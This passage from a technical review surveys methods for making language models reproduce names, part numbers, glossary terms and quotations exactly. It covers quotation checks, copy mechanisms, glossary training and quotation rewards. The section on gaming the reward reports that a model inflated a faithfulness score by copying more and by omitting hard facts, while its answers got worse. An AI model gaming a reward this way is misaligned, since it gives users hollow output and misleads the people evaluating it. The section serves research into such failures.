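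In some settings, up to 4% of the outputs contained a reference that the program couldn't resolve, so the text showed "undefined". That is a much safer failure than a plausible wrong number. But the model can still type a fact as ordinary text, which the program can't control. This may be why the method didn't clearly help with facts that contradict a model's training. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of famous scientists, some with altered facts, and tested how many facts a reader could recover. References raised accuracy from 69% to 72% when the prompt contained no examples, and lowered it from 79.3% to 78.6% when it contained two.

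### Templates with slots

*Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2024) applies the idea to short biographies with a system called SlotSum. A fine-tuned version of BART reads web pages about a person and writes a template, such as "*full name* (born *birth date*) is a professional footballer who plays for *current club*". A second step predicts a value for each slot from the same pages. A program then overwrites the predictions with facts from a trusted source, here the structured data from the person's Wikipedia article.

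With the trusted facts, SlotSum's biographies shared more words with the real ones than plain BART's did (59.5 against 46.0 on ROUGE-1, which measures this overlap). Human annotators who used the biographies to answer three questions about each person scored 2.08 with SlotSum and 1.46 with BART.

The comparison is uneven, because BART didn't have the trusted facts. When Zhu and colleagues put them into the input of both systems, plain BART did slightly better, scoring 69.9 against SlotSum's 68.2. Without the facts, SlotSum's word overlap was about the same as BART's, but it scored 0.21 on an automatic test of factual consistency, against BART's 0.42. The researchers suspect that a slot for a birth date pushes the system to supply one even when the pages don't contain it. So the gain came from the trusted facts, and using a template without checking what fills it may be worse than using no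 template.

The template can also contain errors. For the Spanish footballer Marc Muniesa, the program corrected a wrong date of birth, but the template contained the word "portuguese". The trusted data had no entry for nationality, so the system had learned to write it as ordinary text, which nothing checked.

### Checking quotations afterwards

If the model writes the quotations itself, a program can compare each one with the source. A strict check searches the source for exactly the same characters. It rejects quotations for many harmless differences, such as curly quotation marks instead of straight ones, so most systems use several levels of strictness.

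Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from American treatment guidelines and back every claim with a quotation. Their check first looks for an exact match, then for a match that ignores capitals, spacing, dash style and the guideline's reference numbers. Finally, it accepts an ellipsis if the pieces on either side occur in the source in the same order. The table shows the results for five models. The last column is the share of all claims that were fully supported by genuine quotations, as judged by a model that agreed well with two human annotators.

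| Model | Exact quotations (%) | After allowances (%) | Claims fully supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5 | 94.5 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 66.2 | 13.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 69.0 | 24.9 |

Each allowance lets some errors through. Ignoring capitals is reasonable for prose, but a check that does so would accept "Ipv" for "IPv" in a key, and "equipment" for the defined term "Equipment" in a lease. Allowing ellipses is riskier. If a lease says "The tenant may not keep a dog", the quotation "The tenant may … keep a dog" passes, because both pieces occur in the right order. A system could reduce this risk by showing the reader the omitted words.

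Rejecting every ellipsis would be too strict for legal text. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *GRACE* that a model answering questions about Canadian statutes often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, as lawyers do. Their program accepts such a quotation if every piece occurs in the statute, and removes the question from their dataset if any piece doesn't. They also ran the check on a small model they had fine-tuned on the dataset. With the statute in the prompt, the program couldn't trace 19.5% of the model's quotations. Without the statute, it couldn't trace 83.2%, though the answers still read like fluent legal prose.

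*Fuzzy matching* accepts quotations that are merely similar to the source. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges whether research papers are new, computes

similarity = 2*M* / *T*

Here *M* counts the tokens that match, and *T* counts all the tokens of the quotation and the source passage together. A clause of 40 tokens in which "shall" has become "may" scores 2 × 39 / 80, or 97.5%. Fuzzy matching is therefore useful for finding the passage a quotation came from, but unreliable for checking its wording. Once the program has found the passage, it can replace the quotation with the source's words. If nothing in the source is close, the program should reject the quotation. In OpenNovelty, a finding that an earlier paper undercuts a novelty claim no longer counts against the claim if the supporting quotation fails the check.

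Quotations from speech can cause false alarms because the source may exist in two versions. *TimeStampEval* (2025) notes that an automatic transcript and the official written record can differ in punctuation, contractions and filler words, so a correct quotation from one may not match the other.

Translated quotations share hardly any words with their source, so string matching doesn't work on them. Instead, the model can point to the original sentence, and the program can fetch it and print it beside the translation for a reader or a tested judge to compare. For EU law, the program can replace the model's translation with the official one, because articles have the same number in every official language. For example, it can fetch the official German wording of Article 5.

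A string search is more reliable than a language model for checking whether a quotation is genuine. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gave models legal citations in which the page number led to a different page of the same case. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation for text that quoted the case, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. Searching that page for the words would have exposed nearly all of these errors.

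A string search can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a verified quotation to 98% of its medical claims, yet the quotations fully supported only 37%. One answer advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy and quoted a passage that recommends the aspirin but doesn't mention the week. In most such cases, the missing evidence was in the guideline sections in Claude's context. When a second model searched those sections for better quotations, the supported share rose to 85%.

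## Training experiments: signals that teach a model what to copy

A program that inserts stored strings can't identify which strings in a letter need storing. Training changes the model itself, so it might teach the model to recognize them. Developers can build a copying mechanism into the network, show the model worked examples, or reward the outputs they want.

Training experiments compare a model trained with a signal about what to copy to one trained without it, so if everything else is equal, the signal caused any difference between them. Most of these experiments score shared words or supporting evidence, and few check every character of a span. The CopyGen experiments did check every character, and fine-tuning brought large gains in them, but in another study it didn't eliminate Qwen3-8B's errors on repetitive strings.

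### Choosing between writing a word and copying one

In 2017 a typical summarising network could only write words from a fixed list of perhaps 50,000. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes how such a network summarised a CNN story about Muhammadu Buhari, Nigeria's new president, and put a marker for "unknown word" where his name belonged. The network also replaced rare words that were on its list. The article said Buhari's government would "thwart" criminals, but the summary said it would "destabilize nigeria's economy". A summary of a tennis report said Andy Murray won the first set 6-3, when he had lost it 3-6.

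Their *pointer-generator network* can also copy words from the article. At each step, the network already gives every word of the article an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. The new design reuses them as the probabilities of copying each word. A small added component computes *p*, the probability of writing from the list instead. The probability of a word *w* is then

P(*w*) = *p* × P_list(*w*) + (1 − *p*) × (sum of the attention weights wherever *w* occurs in the article)

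Suppose the network is summarising the pump notice and has reached the model number, HX-4410B. The number isn't on the list, so the first term is zero. If *p* is 0.2 and the number has an attention weight of 0.9, its probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An ordinary word with a list probability of 0.5 and no attention has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The copying mechanism added 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million.

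The network learned when to copy from about 287,000 news articles with human-written highlights, without labels showing which words to protect. It ended up copying most of the time. It copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% in the human highlights. The average value of *p*, the probability of generating a word rather than copying one, was about 0.53 at the end of training and 0.17 in testing. See and colleagues suggest that this is because the network saw the correct previous word at every step of training but had to rely on its own output in testing. Boutkan (2019) suspects in *Point-less* that the network finds copying useful early in training and never properly learns to write.

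Copied words can still make a false sentence. One of the pointer-generator's summaries has Buhari fighting "corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". All the words are in the article, but there violence afflicts the northeast and corruption plagues the whole country. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) traces such errors to attention that moves wrongly from one part of an article to another. The pointer-generator therefore mainly improved reproduction. A network that copies nearly everything will keep most protected spans without having learned to recognise them.

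### Copying a whole name at once

Copying word by word can break up a name of several words. In *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, Xiao and Carenini (2022) let the summariser copy a whole name at once. A separate program first marks the names, dates and similar items in the article. At each step, the summariser chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary and all the marked items. If it chooses an item, it copies the whole item into the summary unchanged.

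The researchers added SpanCopy to PEGASUS, a summariser from Google. In one test article, campaigners wanted to keep a statue in Portsmouth. PEGASUS alone placed the statue in Hampshire, the surrounding county, which the article never mentions, while the version with SpanCopy wrote Portsmouth.

Xiao and Carenini measured entity precision, the share of names in a summary that occur in the source, on four collections of news and scientific articles. They report an average gain of 2.28 percentage points in their introduction but 2.13 in their results table. The gains ranged from 0.7 points on XSum, the BBC collection, to about 4 on arXiv papers, and overlap with the human summaries hardly changed.

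The training data seem to matter more than the mechanism. In XSum, only 40% of the names in the human summaries occur in the article. A model trained on these examples learns to add names that aren't in the article, and SpanCopy doesn't prevent this, so PEGASUS scored 41.2% and SpanCopy 41.9%. After training on the fifth of XSum in which every name in the summary occurs in the article, PEGASUS scored 77.3% and SpanCopy 84.3%. The test articles were filtered in the same way, which made the test easier, so not all of the increase comes from cleaner training data.

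SpanCopy prevents copying errors inside a name, but it relies on the separate program to recognise names. If that program doesn't mark HX-4410B, the summariser can't copy it as a unit. SpanCopy also doesn't cover "relief valve" or Lindgren's quotation, because they aren't names.

### Glossary terms written into the source

Forced decoding imposes a glossary term on the output from outside the model, whereas Dinu and colleagues trained a translation model to take the term from its input. When an English training sentence contained a glossary term and its human translation contained the German equivalent, a program inserted the German word after the English term. "All alternates shall be elected for one term" became "All alternates Stellvertreter shall be elected for one term". The network also received labels marking each word as ordinary text, the English term, or the prescribed translation.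 In a second version, the German word replaced the English term.

The human translation always contained the inserted word, so the model learned that a German word in the English text belongs in the output. About one annotated sentence for every ten ordinary ones was enough. None of the test terms had been in the training glossary, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

The table shows how often the output contained the prescribed term, for glossaries from Wiktionary and the EU. The last column gives the time within which the system finished 99% of the sentences.

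| Method | Wiktionary terms | EU terms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glossary | 76.9% | 76.3% | 0.19 |
| Forced decoding, beam of five | 99.5% | 82.0% | 0.68 |
| Trained, term added | 90.7% | 92.9% | 0.19 |
| Trained, term replaces source word | 93.4% | 94.5% | 0.19–0.20 |

The model already used three-quarters of the required terms without being given them. Adding the required terms to the source text got it to use 60% of the remaining terms from Wiktionary and 70% of those from the EU glossary. Forced decoding did better on one glossary and worse on the other, and took more than three times as long.

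Training also helped with word endings. On a test that included terms needing a different ending from the one in the EU glossary, forced decoding lowered BLEU from 25.0 to 23.7. The model trained with added terms scored 25.4.

Jon and colleagues trained a model to inflect the words it is given. They picked random words from the Czech translation of each training sentence, reduced them to their dictionary forms, and attached them to the end of the English sentence. In their example, the English says that a price increase is planned mainly in larger municipalities, and the attached words are "obec" (municipality) and "plánovat" (to plan). The Czech translation has "obcích" and "plánováno", so the model must learn to inflect the attached words to match it.

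On terms whose form in the reference differed from the one in the glossary, the trained model used the right word in some form 94.9% of the time, about as often as forced decoding. It matched the reference's exact form in 72.6% of cases, compared with 26.0% for forced decoding. The forced system had less training data, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the gap is large. The 72.6% figure understates the model's quality. When the researchers read 100 of its apparent misses, none had a wrong ending and 92 were correct translations that needed another form.

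This kind of training can backfire. When the training terms came from a dictionary and nearly every eligible sentence included one, the model learned to use dictionary words only when they were supplied. Without supplied terms, its BLEU score was 16.5, compared with 32.0 for an ordinary model. Leaving half of the training sentences without terms raised the score to 31.7. Training on marked names or quotations should therefore include plenty of text without marks.

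In both studies, a program finds the terms by looking them up, and the model learns only what to do with them. Unlike a forced decoder, the model can ignore a term, which is an advantage when the glossary is wrong but a drawback when a law prescribes the word.

### Rewards for verbatim quotation

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many answers, a formula or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Preference training* does something similar with pairs of answers, one marked as better.

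*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters that answers a question and adds a quotation from a web page. Its training used both examples and rewards. After a short round of fine-tuning taught it the format, about 75% of its quotations on new material were exact. The decoder could guarantee exact wording by restricting quotations to text that occurs on the page.

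The reward guided the choice of passage. People compared 33,242 pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict which they would prefer, partly by whether the quotation supported the answer. Exact wording alone was of little use. When Menick and colleagues gave the original model a few worked examples and forced it to quote exactly, raters found only 21% of its answers to explanatory questions both plausible and supported. The share rose to 42% when a program instead picked the passage most similar to the answer, and to 67% when the trained model wrote 16 answers and the reward model chose the best.

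The reward model received only the quotation, not the page it came from, so it couldn't detect whether the next sentence retracted the claim. GopherCite also answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and correctly quoted the company's slogan as evidence.

*Quote-Tuning* rewards verbatim wording directly, but the words come from the model's memory and not from a supplied document. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, scored answers with

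QUIP = (25-character strings in the answer that occur in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)

Researchers sampled several answers to each question, paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and trained the model to prefer the first. The average score of Llama 2 7B on questions of the same kind rose from 34.9% to 54.5%.

A single wrong character barely lowers a score like this. A clause of 500 characters contains 476 strings of 25 characters. An error in the middle affects 25 of them, so an otherwise perfect copy still scores 94.7%. The researchers also point out that QUIP doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones.

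A later paper, *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025), describes preference training that favours answers that copy heavily from a supplied document. The trained model answered more accurately than one trained on preference pairs without such answers, which suggests that copying can teach a model to rely on the document more than on its memory.

*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) reports how often models quoted contracts correctly when deciding whether a contract supports a statement. Every quotation was verbatim in 59.7% of the untrained model's answers, compared with 70.1% and 72.9% for two fine-tuned models. One of the fine-tuned models had trained only on verdicts, with no quotations, so at least ten points of improvement came without any signal about copying. A study that rewarded quotation and lacked this control might have credited the reward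 with the whole improvement. Even after training, both models failed the test in more than a quarter of their answers.

### How a model can game the reward

A common reward for faithfulness is

*R* = (sentences that the source supports) / (all sentences in the answer)

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that a model can raise *R* by copying more, without getting better at writing supported sentences. If *c* is the share of copied sentences, *s*_copied the share of those that the source supports, and *s*_own the same share for sentences the model wrote itself, then

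*R* = *s*_own + *c* × (*s*_copied − *s*_own)

In one hand-labelled collection, 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. At those rates, the expected *R* is 90.4% for an answer that copies a quarter of its sentences and 98.1% for one that copies all of them.

During training, Qwen3.5-9B's reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while the copied share of its words rose from 38.8% to 72.8% and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. But the answers got worse, with the score for containing the expected short answers falling from 45.5 to 27.6.

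A model can also raise its expected reward by leaving out hard names. Suppose a summary has three sentences that are certain to be right and a fourth that gives a pump's model number and is right 70% of the time. The expected reward is 3.7/4, or 92.5%, with the fourth sentence and 100% without it. So training on *R* favours dropping the model number, even if readers need it to know which pump is faulty.

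Simple fixes for copying led the model to refuse more questions. When Pham and colleagues subtracted a penalty for copying, the model copied only 11.8% of its words but declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. A penalty for moving away from the original model kept copying steady, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%.

Some rewards account for both missing and superfluous material. The claim-checking reward in *Veri-R1* (2025) divides the number of correctly chosen pieces of evidence by the number either chosen or needed. If a claim needs two passages, choosing both earns 1, choosing only one earns 0.5, and choosing ten that include both earns 0.2. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) rewards a model's reasoning for sharing wording with the key evidence and penalizes overlap with irrelevant passages. Without the penalty, according to the paper, a model could simply copy everything.

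These rewards come closest to teaching recognition, since the model has to work out which passages matter, but someone has to label the right passages in the training data first. A reward for protected spans could use the same fraction with exact strings. If a translation of the pump notice gets six of the eight spans right, alters one and drops one, the reward is 6/9, because the eight correct strings and the altered one make nine in all. Omitting spans would lower the reward, and so would copying the whole notice, because untranslated English would lack the German forms.

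### Training that discourages copying

Other training pushes models away from exact wording. Pham and colleagues' remedy gives credit only to sentences the model wrote itself, that the source supports, and that say more than the question did. Across four models and five collections, it typically cut the error rate in such sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones.

This is the wrong lesson for quotations. The method treats a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim runs of five words or more. The sentence "Lindgren said: 'We don't trust that valve'" has seven words, five of them in such a run, so it earns nothing, like an invented sentence. "Lindgren said the company had lost confidence in the valve" could earn full credit. The researchers say that ordinary faithfulness rewards suit applications that need verbatim quotation. Names and part numbers are usually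 too short to trigger the rule. Qwen3.5-9B gave the expected short answers about equally often before and after this training (45.5 and 44.9). The study did not measure the accuracy of long quotations.

Companies also have a legal reason to stop models from reciting books and articles. *ParaPO* (2025) describes training that reduces word-for-word reproduction of texts a model has memorised. The limitations it lists concern larger models and looser kinds of memorisation, such as repeating a book's characters and events. They don't cover whether the training makes a model worse at quoting a document that the user supplies.

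Copying a pasted text and reciting a memorised one are in principle separate abilities, since token induction heads can copy a text the model has never seen. The risk is greatest when a text is both pasted and memorised, such as a famous speech or a standard software licence, because the training may discourage the output the user asks for. A researcher could test for this by having a model copy widely reprinted passages and newly written ones of the same length, before and after the training. If copying accuracy fell only on the reprinted passages, that would be good evidence of harm.

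Models also learn to improve users' prose. The most relevant evidence comes from the Resisting Correction task, where training to follow instructions made larger models more likely to correct a sentence they were told to repeat. But those models date from 2023 or earlier, and their training covered far more than editing, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from training in good style.

### Published rules and a test of them

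AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and use them in training. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that a model transforming a text, for example by translating or editing it, should leave alone whatever the user or developer didn't ask it to change. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, and a user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that intent. A request to "polish this letter" doesn't mention the quotations in it, so the model has to infer that they should stay unchanged.

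OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow instructions from the company, developers and users. A publisher that builds an editing tool can therefore tell the model never to alter words inside quotation marks, so its journalists don't have to remember to ask for this.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly gives reasons for how Claude should behave and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. It asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If a user only wants a letter to flow better, rewording a quotation in it would be too liberal.

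Rules of this kind address recognition. A model that has learned to leave account numbers alone can still miscopy one.

OpenAI tests whether its models follow its rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test came out in March 2026, so it measures compliance with the rules as they stood before the October revision.

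It has no separate score for quoting, translating or editing, and it couldn't give a precise one because it averages fewer than three prompts per clause. A model that passed all three prompts on a clause could still violate that clause as much as 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. A more direct test would be to have a model polish several hundred texts like the pump notice, then use a program to search each result for the permitted forms of every span.
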